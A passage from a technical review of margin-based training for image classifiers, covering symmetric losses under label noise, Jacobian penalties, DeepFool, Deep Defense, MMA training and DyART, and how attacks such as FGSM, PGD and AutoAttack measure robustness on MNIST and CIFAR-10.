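Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for more classes. Under mild conditions, the only convex symmetric loss is the average of all the logits minus the logit of the given label, again up to scaling and shifting.

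The large margin loss is symmetric too if it sums over the rival classes and no distance reaches the target. Each pair of classes contributes a distance that changes sign when the two classes swap roles, while its denominator stays the same. When we add up the losses for all labels, these distances cancel. Take the cat image with logits 4, 1 and 0, and suppose that every gap has a gradient norm of 1:

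| Label | Cross-entropy | Margin loss, maximum over rivals | Margin loss, sum over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.07 | γ − 3 | 2γ − 7 |
| Dog | 3.07 | γ + 3 | 2γ + 2 |
| Frog | 4.07 | γ + 4 | 2γ + 5 |
| Total | 7.20 | 3γ + 4 | 6γ |
| Total if all logits were equal | 3.30 | 3γ | 6γ |

Only the last column has the same total in both cases. With the other two losses, confident predictions raise the total, so random labels push the network toward less confident ones.

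Elsayed and colleagues used the sum on CIFAR-10, where their targets were so high that the hinge at the input was almost always active. This probably made their margin term close to symmetric, which could explain much of the lead of 4 to 10 points. On MNIST they used the maximum, which is not symmetric. At 80% noise, the l2 model led by only 2.5 points there, and the l-infinity model had no lead. This explanation follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have tested it. It also leaves out the clipping and the cross-entropy term that they added to the loss.

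A network can still memorize a finite training set with a symmetric loss, but an active hinge changes which images have the most influence. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the given label's logit is −(1 − p), where p is now the probability of that label. An image with p = 0.99 hardly affects the update, while a mislabeled image with p = 0.01 affects it about 99 times as much. Mislabeled images therefore dominate late in training. If the hinge stays active, correctly classified images keep their influence on the margin term. Lemire Paquin and colleagues attribute the unhinged loss's robustness to this.

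### Clipping and weighting by gradient norm

Some robust losses do the opposite and reduce the influence of images that the network gets wrong. One is the mean absolute error, 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label. Its derivative with respect to that label's logit is −p(1 − p), so an image with p = 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence it has under cross-entropy. The ramp loss, a hinge loss with an upper limit, has a similar effect because it is flat once it reaches that limit.

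The clipped large margin loss is a ramp in the linearized distance. With two classes, it is symmetric, meaning that an image's losses under the two labels sum to a constant, if the clip is at exactly 2γ. For example, with γ = 5 and a clip of 10, an image at distance 3 has a loss of 2 with one label and 8 with the other, and an image at distance 7 has losses of 0 and 10.

Whether clipping explains the results depends on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, where the targets were far above the mean estimated distance, clipping at 2γ would leave nearly all the mislabeled images in the loss. Clipping just above γ would remove most misclassified images from the margin term, including correctly labeled ones that the network has not yet learned.

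With the fixed denominator, each image also has a weight of one over its gradient norm. At first this weight can't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, because swapping two labels changes the sign of the gap between them but not the norm of its gradient. To memorize a wrong label, the network later has to make the gap change sign over a short distance, which usually requires a steep slope. The steeper slope lowers the image's weight, which could slow the memorization. Testing this would require gradient norms for the mislabeled images at several stages of training.

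### Training on few examples

In the second test, Elsayed and colleagues removed training images at random and kept the labels correct. On their smallest MNIST set, which had 68 images (about seven per digit), the margin loss was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was about 2.5 points more accurate with both roughly 2,500 and 500 images (5% and 1% of the data).

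On MNIST, the all-layer margin models also did better than a published Bayesian active learning method, which uses estimates of a network's uncertainty to choose the images that people should label next. The margin models' training images were chosen at random. But networks and training settings can differ between papers, so the loss may not account for all of the advantage.

### A bound that depends on the margin

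Theory gives a reason to expect larger margins to help when training examples are few. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) bound a network's generalization gap by covering the space of possible images with small balls. If every training image has a margin above γ, the network assigns the same class to every image in a ball of radius γ/2 that contains a training image. Larger margins allow larger balls, so fewer balls cover the space and fewer training images are needed to represent it.

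For m training images and data that vary in k dimensions, the main term of the bound is proportional to

1 / √(m γ^k).

Doubling every margin has the same effect on this term as multiplying the training set by 2^k, which is 1,024 for k = 10. The absolute values are less useful, because with ten classes, a million balls and 50,000 training images, the main term is about 17, while the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound is also no reason to expect a benefit when labels are wrong, because it depends on the smallest margin in the training set, and memorizing wrong labels makes some margins very small.

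The margin is unknown, so Sokolić and colleagues bound it from below. Their bound is a multiple of the smallest gap between outputs, divided by the largest norm of the outputs' Jacobian near the image. They multiply the gap by √2 where the proof requires dividing by √2, so their bounds are twice as large as they should be. The mistake doesn't affect their training method, which adds the average squared Jacobian norm at the training images to the loss.

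Like the cross-Lipschitz penalty, this one directly reduces slopes. Test accuracies with and without it were as follows:

| Dataset and network | Training images | Baseline | With Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer | 1,000 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, four-layer | 50,000 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2,500 | 60.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 50,000 | 87.4% | 89.0% |
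| CIFAR-10, residual | 2,500 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 50,000, augmented | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, residual | full set | 28.3% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet, residual | full set, augmented | 46.8% | 47.5% |

Within each dataset, the gains were largest with the fewest training images. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the penalty added 5 to 7 points, compared with about 2.5 for the large margin loss with a similar number of images, although the networks and baselines differed. On ImageNet, data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the gain from 7.4 points to 0.8.

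For the residual networks, Sokolić and colleagues penalized the derivatives with respect to hidden activations, which takes less computation than the full penalty, so those gains did not come from penalizing input gradients directly. This simpler penalty made training on ImageNet 58% slower, while the full penalty made training on MNIST ten times slower.

*Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021), a survey, cites this work to support its conclusion that large margins help deep networks generalize. The experiments are better evidence that the penalty helps than that larger margins are the reason, because Sokolić and colleagues measured accuracy, output gaps and Jacobian norms but not distances to the boundary.

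### What the experiments did not control

Elsayed and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The 2.5-point lead on MNIST is too large to be due to the choice of the 10,000 test images, but a different random initialization or set of flipped labels might change it. With only 68 training images, accuracy also depends heavily on which images are used. Sokolić and colleagues repeated their tests of fully connected networks on five random training sets.

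Tuning could matter even more. The margin loss has several settings that cross-entropy lacks, including the target, the norm and the clip, and each adds a chance to find a combination that works well. Optimizers and learning rates also differed between the losses. With wrong labels, a network may do best if training stops before it memorizes them, so changing the learning rate alone could alter the ranking of the losses.

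Elsayed and colleagues chose settings using 5,000 validation images, and it is unclear whether the labels on these images were clean in the noise experiments. If 80% of them were wrong too, the predictions of models with true accuracies of 96.4% and 93.9% would differ by only about 14 label matches out of 5,000, which is a weak basis for choosing settings. If the labels were clean, the experiment depended on having 5,000 reliable labels. The baseline network of Sokolić and colleagues reached 97.6% on MNIST by training on only 5,000 clean images, which is higher than either loss achieved with 55,000 images at 80% noise.

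The small-data test has a similar problem. If the validation set stayed at 5,000 images, choosing the settings used more than 70 times as many labels as training did. Someone with only 68 labeled images could not tune the loss that way.

None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked for repeated runs or a comparison with losses designed for noisy labels, and one called the experiments sufficient.

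### Noise-robust training since then

Later research on robust losses has mostly looked for a compromise between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. Networks trained with cross-entropy learn quickly but eventually memorize the wrong labels. The mean absolute error resists them, but its small gradients slow training and often leave the network less accurate on clean test data. The generalized cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu, from 2018, moves between the two with a single setting q:

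(1 − p^q) / q.

It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals the mean absolute error at q = 1.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead combine the unhinged loss with the mean absolute error, so that badly misclassified images have less influence on training while correctly classified ones keep theirs. They report results competitive with earlier robust losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested labels flipped uniformly at random, labels flipped between similar classes, and naturally occurring label errors. Elsayed and colleagues did not try the last two. The main comparison includes seven other losses, but not the large margin loss.

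Other methods do more than change the loss. Some estimate how often each class receives each wrong label and correct for it. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (2026) and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) both cite two well-known alternatives, Co-teaching and DivideMix. In Co-teaching, two networks train together, and each selects low-loss images for the other, on the assumption that these images are more likely to have correct labels. DivideMix separates the training images by their loss and treats those whose labels are probably wrong as unlabeled. Comparing the large margin loss with these methods, using the same network and validation labels, would show whether it is still useful against label noise.

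## Training on computed near-minimal perturbations

The linearized distance uses one gradient, taken at the image. An alternative that takes more computation is to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary and train the network to move that point farther from the image. The search may miss the nearest point, but it confirms that the class changes where it stops, which a single linear step cannot do.

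### Repeating the linear step

DeepFool, the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts at the image and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the logit gap to each rival class, and its gradient, at the current point.
2. Choose the rival class with the smallest linearized distance.
3. Move by the shortest change that would close this gap if it were linear.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

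The perturbation is the sum of all the moves. Since the moves can approach the boundary without ever crossing it, DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%. On the earlier examples, it gives these distances before the lengthening:

| Gap | Start | Moves | DeepFool's distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | 2 | 0.75, 0.225, 0.025, … | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 − x² | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
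| tanh(5x) | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 2a² − b | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

Repeating the step corrects an estimate that is too small, as in the first row, but not one that is too large, because the first move then reaches or crosses the boundary and DeepFool stops. Searching back along the line would find the true distance in the second and third rows, but not in the last, where the nearest boundary point lies in another direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and say that it might not find the smallest perturbation.

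On real networks, DeepFool found smaller perturbations than earlier methods. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, its average perturbation was 20% of the image's l2 norm. An older optimization method needed 25%, and FGSM needed 100% to change the class of nine images in ten. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 2.3%, 2.4% and 12%. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on that network using a laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for the older method. At that speed, one pass through 50,000 training images would still take DeepFool 15 hours, so training on such searches requires faster hardware, fewer steps or both.

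### The exact gradient of the margin

Suppose a search has found the nearest boundary point x̂, at distance d from the image x. Training requires the gradient of d with respect to the weights θ. In l2, we can derive this gradient from two facts, even though x̂ moves when θ changes.

The point x̂ stays on the boundary, so the gap there stays at zero. If a dash marks a rate of change during training, then

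∇g(x̂)·x̂′ + (∂g(x̂)/∂θ)·θ′ = 0.

The line from x to x̂ also meets the boundary at a right angle, so it points straight down the gradient:

(x̂ − x)/d = −∇g(x̂) / ‖∇g(x̂)‖₂.

The distance grows at the rate at which x̂ moves along this line. Taking the dot product of x̂′ with the unit vector above, and using the first equation to replace ∇g(x̂)·x̂′, gives

d′ = (∂g(x̂)/∂θ)·θ′ / ‖∇g(x̂)‖₂.

This is true for any update of the weights, so the gradient of the margin is

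∂d/∂θ = (∂g(x̂)/∂θ) / ‖∇g(x̂)‖_q,

with q = 2 for l2 distances. For example, if an update raises the gap at x̂ by 0.2, and the gap falls by 4 per unit of distance there, the boundary moves back by 0.05.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun et al., 2023) proves the formula for every l_p norm with p ≥ 1. The l-infinity norm needs a separate argument because it isn't differentiable everywhere. At the nearest boundary point x̂, the gap has zero slope in any pixel that has moved by less than the full distance. Only the pixels that have moved the full distance matter, and their distances from the original values all change at the same rate. The proof assumes that the gap is differentiable at x̂ and that x̂ moves smoothly. It also works if x̂ is the nearest boundary point only within its own neighbourhood, in which case the formula describes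 the distance to that part of the boundary.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) had already derived a version for smooth norms, which do not include l-infinity. Their formula is missing a minus sign and would shrink the margins if used as printed, but their training method moves the weights in the right direction.

The formula contains no second derivatives. Computing the numerator takes one ordinary backward pass with x̂ as the input. The denominator is a number, and treating it as a constant during the update is exact here but an approximation in the large margin loss.

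### The same update at the wrong point

With the fixed denominator, the large margin loss tries to increase the distance by following

(∂g(x)/∂θ) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

This has the same form as the exact gradient, but its two parts come from the image x instead of the boundary point x̂. The difference matters even for a linear gap. In the earlier model with features t and 10t − 9, the gap is αt + β(10t − 9). At α = β = 1, the image is at t = 1 and the boundary is at t = 9/11 ≈ 0.82. Evaluating the formula at the two points gives:

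| Derivative with respect to | At the image | At the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| α, the weight of the flat feature | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| β, the weight of the steep feature | 0.091 | −0.074 |
| A common scale for both | 0.182 | 0 |

The boundary column is the exact gradient, and the image column is the shortcut's update, which leaves the boundary where it was.

The result in the last row holds in general. If s multiplies every logit, the gap becomes s·g, and its derivative with respect to s is g. The gap is zero at x̂, so the exact gradient does not favor larger logits, but it is positive at x for any correctly classified image, so the shortcut always favors them there.

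For a linear gap w·x + b in l2, the change of evaluation point accounts for exactly the term that the shortcut drops. The derivative of the gap with respect to w is the input itself, and the boundary point is x̂ = x − g(x)w/‖w‖². Dividing x̂ by ‖w‖ gives

x/‖w‖ − g(x)w/‖w‖³,

which is what the quotient rule gives for g(x)/‖w‖. A cheap repair of the large margin loss would therefore be to take the single linear step and compute the update where it lands. In a deep network, that would remove most of the reward for scaling whenever the step lands close to the boundary.

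Xu and colleagues criticize the loss proposed by Elsayed and colleagues as inaccurate and too computationally demanding, but the second criticism applies only to the version without the fixed denominator.

### Deep Defense

*Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) trains on DeepFool's distance in the most direct way, by treating the whole search as part of the network and differentiating through it. Each DeepFool step becomes a module that combines the original network, which computes the gap, with a reversed copy that has the same weights and computes the gap's gradient. Five steps produce a computation about ten times as long as a forward pass, and training has to backpropagate through all of it.

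Let r be the length of DeepFool's perturbation divided by the norm of the image. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ · Σ exp(−c·r) over correct images + λ · Σ exp(d·r) over misclassified images,

where λ, c and d are positive settings. The first sum encourages large perturbations for images that the network classifies correctly. For misclassified images, the second encourages small ones, so that the boundary comes closer and the image can cross to the correct side.

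Yan and colleagues chose the exponential after finding that a linear penalty made it hard to balance accuracy and robustness. A few images with very large distances dominated the sum, while those near the boundary had too little influence. With the exponential, if c were 25, an image with r = 0.02 would have about seven times the influence of one with r = 0.1.

Differentiating through the search is sometimes no better than using the linear estimate. If DeepFool's first step crosses the boundary, the search stops and returns the linearized distance. For the earlier gap tanh(kx) at x = 0.5, this happens at every k, so training can still raise the measured distance just by flattening the gap. When the steps converge on the boundary and the input is a single number, differentiating through the search gives the same gradient as the exact formula, which needs only one backward pass.

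Yan and colleagues fine-tuned networks that were already trained. They measured robustness by the average of r over the test images, again using DeepFool:

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, Deep Defense | r, ordinary | r, adversarial training | r, Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.31% | 98.65% | 11.1% | 16.2% | 22.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.02% | 99.34% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 28.4% |
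| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 79.74% | 81.70% | 2.59% | 3.05% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 89.64% | 89.96% | 4.20% | 5.25% | 5.58% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on all four networks, which is unusual for a defense. On each dataset, the advantage over adversarial training was much larger for the less accurate network (39% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10) than for the more accurate one (6 to 8%).

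These distances are weak evidence of robustness, because the same algorithm was used for both training and testing. A network that had learned to make DeepFool take overlong steps would score well. The FGSM results provide a partial check. On the more accurate CIFAR-10 network, Deep Defense kept 70.7% accuracy at a moderate perturbation size, compared with 58.9% for adversarial training and 49.2% for the ordinary network. At twice that size, Deep Defense's accuracy is exactly 50.00% on every network in the results table, so Yan and colleagues presumably chose the size to produce that figure. Neither test measures robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

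### MMA training

Ding and colleagues kept the search outside the differentiation. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, finds a boundary point, treats it as a fixed input and trains the network on it. The objective they started from is

Σ max(0, d_max − d) over correct images + β · Σ cross-entropy over misclassified images,

where d is the true margin, d_max is a target and β balances the two sums. Apart from its treatment of misclassified images, this is the large margin loss with the true distance in place of the estimate. Like that loss, and unlike the support vector machine, it raises the average margin and not the smallest one.

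#### Finding the boundary point

For each correctly classified image, the search runs PGD at the margin found for that image in the previous epoch. It then keeps the direction of the resulting perturbation and uses ten steps of bisection to find the length at which the gap is zero. Unlike DeepFool, the search can therefore move back towards the image if PGD went too far. It uses 40 PGD steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Since a bisection step needs only a forward pass, bisection adds roughly 50% to the computation of the PGD steps on CIFAR-10.

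Training lowers the cross-entropy at the boundary point if the margin is below d_max and ignores that point otherwise. The search actually looks for a point where the true class has a probability of one half, which is slightly nearer to the input than the real boundary when there are more than two classes. The cross-entropy there is always 0.69, however large the margin is, so it cannot show whether training is working. Ding and colleagues instead monitored the average margin on 5,000 validation images and kept the network for which it was largest.

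As Xu and colleagues point out, this update leaves out the factor 1/‖∇g(x̂)‖. For a single image, that changes only the length of the update, but over a batch it changes the images' relative weights, so the combined update does not follow the gradient of the average margin. If the gap falls ten times as steeply at one image's boundary point as at another's, the exact gradient gives the first image's term a tenth of the second's weight, while MMA training weights both equally.

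#### Why a fixed perturbation size can fail

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation size ε for every image. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a loss based on the logit gap, if ε equals an image's margin, lowering the worst loss within ε raises that margin. If ε is smaller than the margin, training raises a lower bound on it. If ε is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. For an image 2 units from the boundary, reducing the loss 8 units away does not reliably reduce the loss at 2 units.

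Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this explanation. Adversarial training at ε = 24/255 failed completely, with 10.9% clean accuracy. When they raised ε gradually from zero to the same value over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4%.

They also tracked the l2 margins of 500 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 with adversarial training at ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% with MMA training. Ding and colleagues conclude that adversarial training stops making progress on difficult images. But a misclassified image has no margin, and the adversarially trained network misclassified about 35% of the test images, compared with about 18% for the MMA network. Much of the difference in margins may therefore be a difference in ordinary accuracy.

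#### Results

The CIFAR-10 networks were 28-layer wide residual networks trained only on CIFAR-10 images. Ding and colleagues attacked each image with PGD from ten random starts and with perturbations computed on 31 other networks, and counted the image as robust only if every attack failed. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

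| Training, l-infinity | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

MMA training was much less sensitive to its target than adversarial training was to ε. At a perturbation size of 8/255, though, it beat adversarial training by only 0.7 points, and a second MMA run with the same setting but a different random seed scored 46.0%, below adversarial training. TRADES was almost 6 points better at that size.

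On MNIST, the results at l-infinity sizes of 0.3 and 0.4 were:

| Training | Clean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 98.96% | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, ε raised gradually to 0.45 | 98.89% | 93.3% | 87.3% |
| MMA, d_max = 0.45 | 98.95% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| TRADES | 99.47% | 94.1% | 0.1% |

Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 gave almost no protection at ε = 0.4. MMA training, which had a higher target, protected well at that size, but so did adversarial training with a gradually increasing ε. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a perturbation size for each image brought no extra benefit in this test. MMA did have an advantage for l2 distances on MNIST. With d_max = 6, the Carlini–Wagner attack found an average perturbation of 2.76 and clean accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 2.53 and 91.8% for adversarial training at ε = 4.

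#### Flat gaps and weak searches

Flattening the gap around an image doesn't change the true margin, but it can keep a gradient-based search from finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues found that networks trained only on boundary points and misclassified images had very flat losses around the data, which made PGD less effective during training. They therefore added the cross-entropy on clean images, with a weight of one third, to make the loss less flat.

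Comparing attacks shows the size of the problem. For d_max = 32/255 without the extra term, accuracy at 8/255 was 53.7% under PGD on the network itself and 46.3% once perturbations from other networks were included. With the extra term, the figures were 50.2% and 47.2%. For ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, they differed by only 0.02 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues list a large difference as a warning sign of gradient masking. Ding and colleagues think masking is unlikely, because a gradient-free attack on 100 images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. But that test was small and used only one attack, and the transferred perturbations had already shown that PGD missed some adversarial examples.

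Xu and colleagues retrained MMA on a wider version of the network, again without extra data, and evaluated it with AutoAttack. It reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.7% and 53.2% for adversarial training on the same network. Ding and colleagues had reported a small lead for MMA, but here it trailed by 9 points at 8/255. Differences in architecture and training may explain some of this change, since adversarial training gained a lot from the new set-up and MMA didn't.

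### DyART

Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to follow the exact margin gradient, including the factor that MMA training leaves out, and to favour images with small margins. Brooks and colleagues later included DyART in a comparison with the large margin loss.

#### Margins that pull against each other

All the images share one set of weights, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image may move it towards another. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by using the margin gradient to compute the boundary's speed relative to each image, or the rate at which that image's margin changes during an update. They applied one step of adversarial training to two partly trained 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, one with only ordinary training and one that already had 42% robust accuracy. Among the images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had shrinking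 margins on the first network and 29.4% on the second, even though the update was computed on those images.

An example with two images shows why a convex penalty might help. Put images of different classes at 0 and 1 on a line, with the boundary at 0.3. The margins are 0.3 and 0.7, and they add up to 1 wherever the boundary goes, so a loss that rewards the average margin has no reason to move it. DyART's penalty is

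h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise,

where R is the margin. Its slope has size exp(−αR). At α = 3, that is 0.41 for the nearer image and 0.12 for the other, so training moves the boundary away from the nearer image until both margins are 0.5. The cutoff r₀ removes images that are already far from the boundary.

On the ordinarily trained network, one DyART step reduced the margins of 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of the boundary, compared with 29.2% for adversarial training. In longer runs, consistently fewer margins shrank under DyART, but some always shrank under both methods.

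#### The soft boundary

Finding the nearest point with ten classes normally requires a separate gradient for each rival class at every step. To avoid this, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth maximum:

Φ(x) = z_y − (1/β) · log Σ_{j≠y} exp(β z_j),

where z_y is the true class's logit and β is set to 5. The soft boundary is where Φ = 0, and each search step needs only one gradient of Φ. The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, so the soft boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. Increasing the soft margin therefore raises a lower bound on the real margin. The true logit gap at the soft boundary is at most log(9)/5 = 0.44 for ten classes. MMA training uses the same construction with β = 1, which allows a gap of up to 2.2.

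The soft boundary restores a little of the reward for larger logits. Multiplying every logit by s affects the soft boundary just as multiplying β by s does, moving it outwards, towards the real boundary. This reward is limited, unlike the one under the fixed denominator, because the soft boundary can't pass the real one. It is also smaller with DyART's β than with MMA's.

#### Training steps and cost

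A margin exists only for images on the correct side of the boundary, so DyART starts with a burn-in of ten epochs of ordinary training. After that, each update has four parts:

1. For each image with Φ > 0, run 20 steps of a search called FAB, which resembles DeepFool but pulls each step back towards the original image.
2. Discard points that are too far from the soft boundary, or where too many pixels have moved in the wrong direction.
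3. Compute the exact margin gradient at the remaining points and weight each by exp(−αR), leaving out margins above r₀.
4. Multiply the result by λ, add the gradient of the cross-entropy on the clean images, and update the weights.

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 and λ = 1,000. About 95% of the points passed the checks in part 2. For a point to be nearest in l-infinity, the gap must also have almost no slope in pixels that have not moved the full distance. Points found in 20 steps rarely meet this condition, so DyART doesn't require it. The gradient formula is therefore exact, but DyART usually evaluates it at points that are not the nearest ones.

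The search for near-minimal perturbations takes most of the training time. For 128 CIFAR-10 images on an 18-layer network, one training iteration took 46 milliseconds with ordinary training, 531 with ten-step adversarial training and 1,171 with DyART. DyART therefore took about 25 times as long as ordinary training, while the large margin loss added only 20 to 60% to training time.

#### Results

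Xu and colleagues tested DyART under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a 28-layer wide residual network. They did not report results on MNIST.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.7% | 79.1% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.6% | 79.2% | 54.7% | 20.8% |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.1% | 78.7% | 54.8% | 21.6% |
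| DyART, α = 3, with generated images | 93.7% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 22.8% |

Without extra data, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher than that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was about the same. It led TRADES by only 0.4 points in robust accuracy. Changing DyART's settings moved its robust accuracy between 53.5% and 54.8%, so this lead could depend on tuning. DyART had a clearer advantage over TRADES on clean images, where it was 2.6 points more accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 18.0%, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training and 17.8% for the best of the other methods tested.

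The row with α = 0 removes the exponential weighting and treats all margins below the cutoff alike. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed the same, within the reported spread. This isn't surprising, because the weighting was already nearly flat in the main experiment, where α = 3 and the weight falls only from 1 to 0.83 as the margin rises from 0 to the cutoff of 16/255 (0.063). Higher values of α raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness at large perturbations. At α = 8, with the other settings unchanged, clean accuracy was 86.4%, while robust accuracy fell to 53.9% at 8/255 and 20.1% at 16/255.

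The large gap between DyART and MMA must therefore come mostly from something else. The cutoff does not seem to explain it. DyART ignored margins above 16/255 in the main experiment, while the retrained MMA model had a target of 32/255. But DyART still scored 53.5% at 8/255 in a run that raised the cutoff to 32/255 and also changed α and λ. The exact weighting by slope and the different search could still explain the gap, but Xu and colleagues did not test either separately.

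The last row of the table shows the result of adding ten million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The images raised accuracy at 8/255 by about 9 points, far more than any change of loss function in the table except the switch away from MMA. Xu and colleagues give no result for adversarial training on the same generated images, so the 63.9% doesn't show how much DyART itself contributed.

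## Attacks on models trained with the loss: MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported that networks trained with the large margin loss withstood gradient attacks much better than networks trained with cross-entropy. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a simplified version of the loss, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. The 2018 attacks were too weak to rule out such a result for the earlier networks.

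### The 2018 attacks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked their networks with FGSM and IFGSM under an l-infinity limit ε. They ran white-box tests and black-box tests that used perturbations transferred from another network.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best margin model classified 90% of the images correctly in the black-box test, compared with 67% for cross-entropy. In a supplementary comparison under white-box attack, one margin model did better than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and another came close.

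On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the margin loss raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points under a transferred attack. Elsayed and colleagues also compared their models with Parseval networks, whose training limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. On ImageNet, the largest gain over common baselines was 11 points.

The same ε is a mild test on MNIST but an extreme one on CIFAR-10. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, it is a third of the usual MNIST limit but more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. In the later AutoAttack tests of Xu and colleagues, the best network kept 22.8% accuracy at 16/255. A network trained without any attacks is unlikely to be robust at 25/255, so the 14 points are probably mostly due to the perturbations transferring poorly.

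### What these attacks could show

The 90% on MNIST is only an upper limit on robust accuracy because, as Goodfellow noted, attacks tend to overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a network.

The black-box tests use perturbations from another network, so masked gradients in the target cannot weaken them, and masking alone cannot explain the 23-point lead on MNIST. But transferred perturbations work only where two networks share a weakness. If the source network was trained with cross-entropy, the cross-entropy target resembles it more closely than the margin model does, and could lose more accuracy even if both targets had the same input margins.

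Transfer attacks can also miss many perturbations when the two networks are trained with the same method, as happened with the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues.

White-box attacks avoid this problem, but they depend on the target's gradients. FGSM and IFGSM normally follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, which can round to zero when the logit gaps are very large. The all-layer MNIST models were especially prone to this failure because their output penalty rewarded gaps in the hundreds. White-box results against them need to be checked with a second attack that doesn't depend on the size of the logits, but such checks were not yet routine in 2018.

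### Matyasko and Chau's margin objective

There is better evidence for a related method. Matyasko and Chau reported in 2017 that their margin objective made networks more robust and reduced overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018), they compared the l2 version of that objective with other defenses on MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers and a small convolutional network ten times each.

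They measured robustness by the average l2 size of the perturbation that an attack needed, as a percentage of the image's l2 norm. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The third attack, their own, continues until the network is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the original one.

| Network and training | Test error | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | High-confidence attack |
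|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 1.46% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 17.3% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 0.90% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 29.9% |
| Fully connected, virtual adversarial | 0.84% | 24.4% | 21.5% | 35.5% |
| Fully connected, margin objective | 0.84% | 26.2% | 23.0% | 45.3% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.64% | 15.7% | 14.8% | 20.7% |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 0.55% | 21.5% | 19.1% | 28.6% |
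| Convolutional, virtual adversarial | 0.60% | 22.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Convolutional, margin objective | 0.54% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 47.0% |

Virtual adversarial training teaches a network to keep its output probabilities steady under small perturbations, and it needs no labels to compute them.

The Carlini–Wagner attack found the smallest perturbations on every network, so its column gives the tightest upper bounds. Under this attack, the margin objective increased the average perturbation by 85% on the fully connected network and 52% on the convolutional one. The increases over adversarial training were much smaller, at 10% and 18%. The margin networks also had the lowest test error in the table, or tied for lowest.

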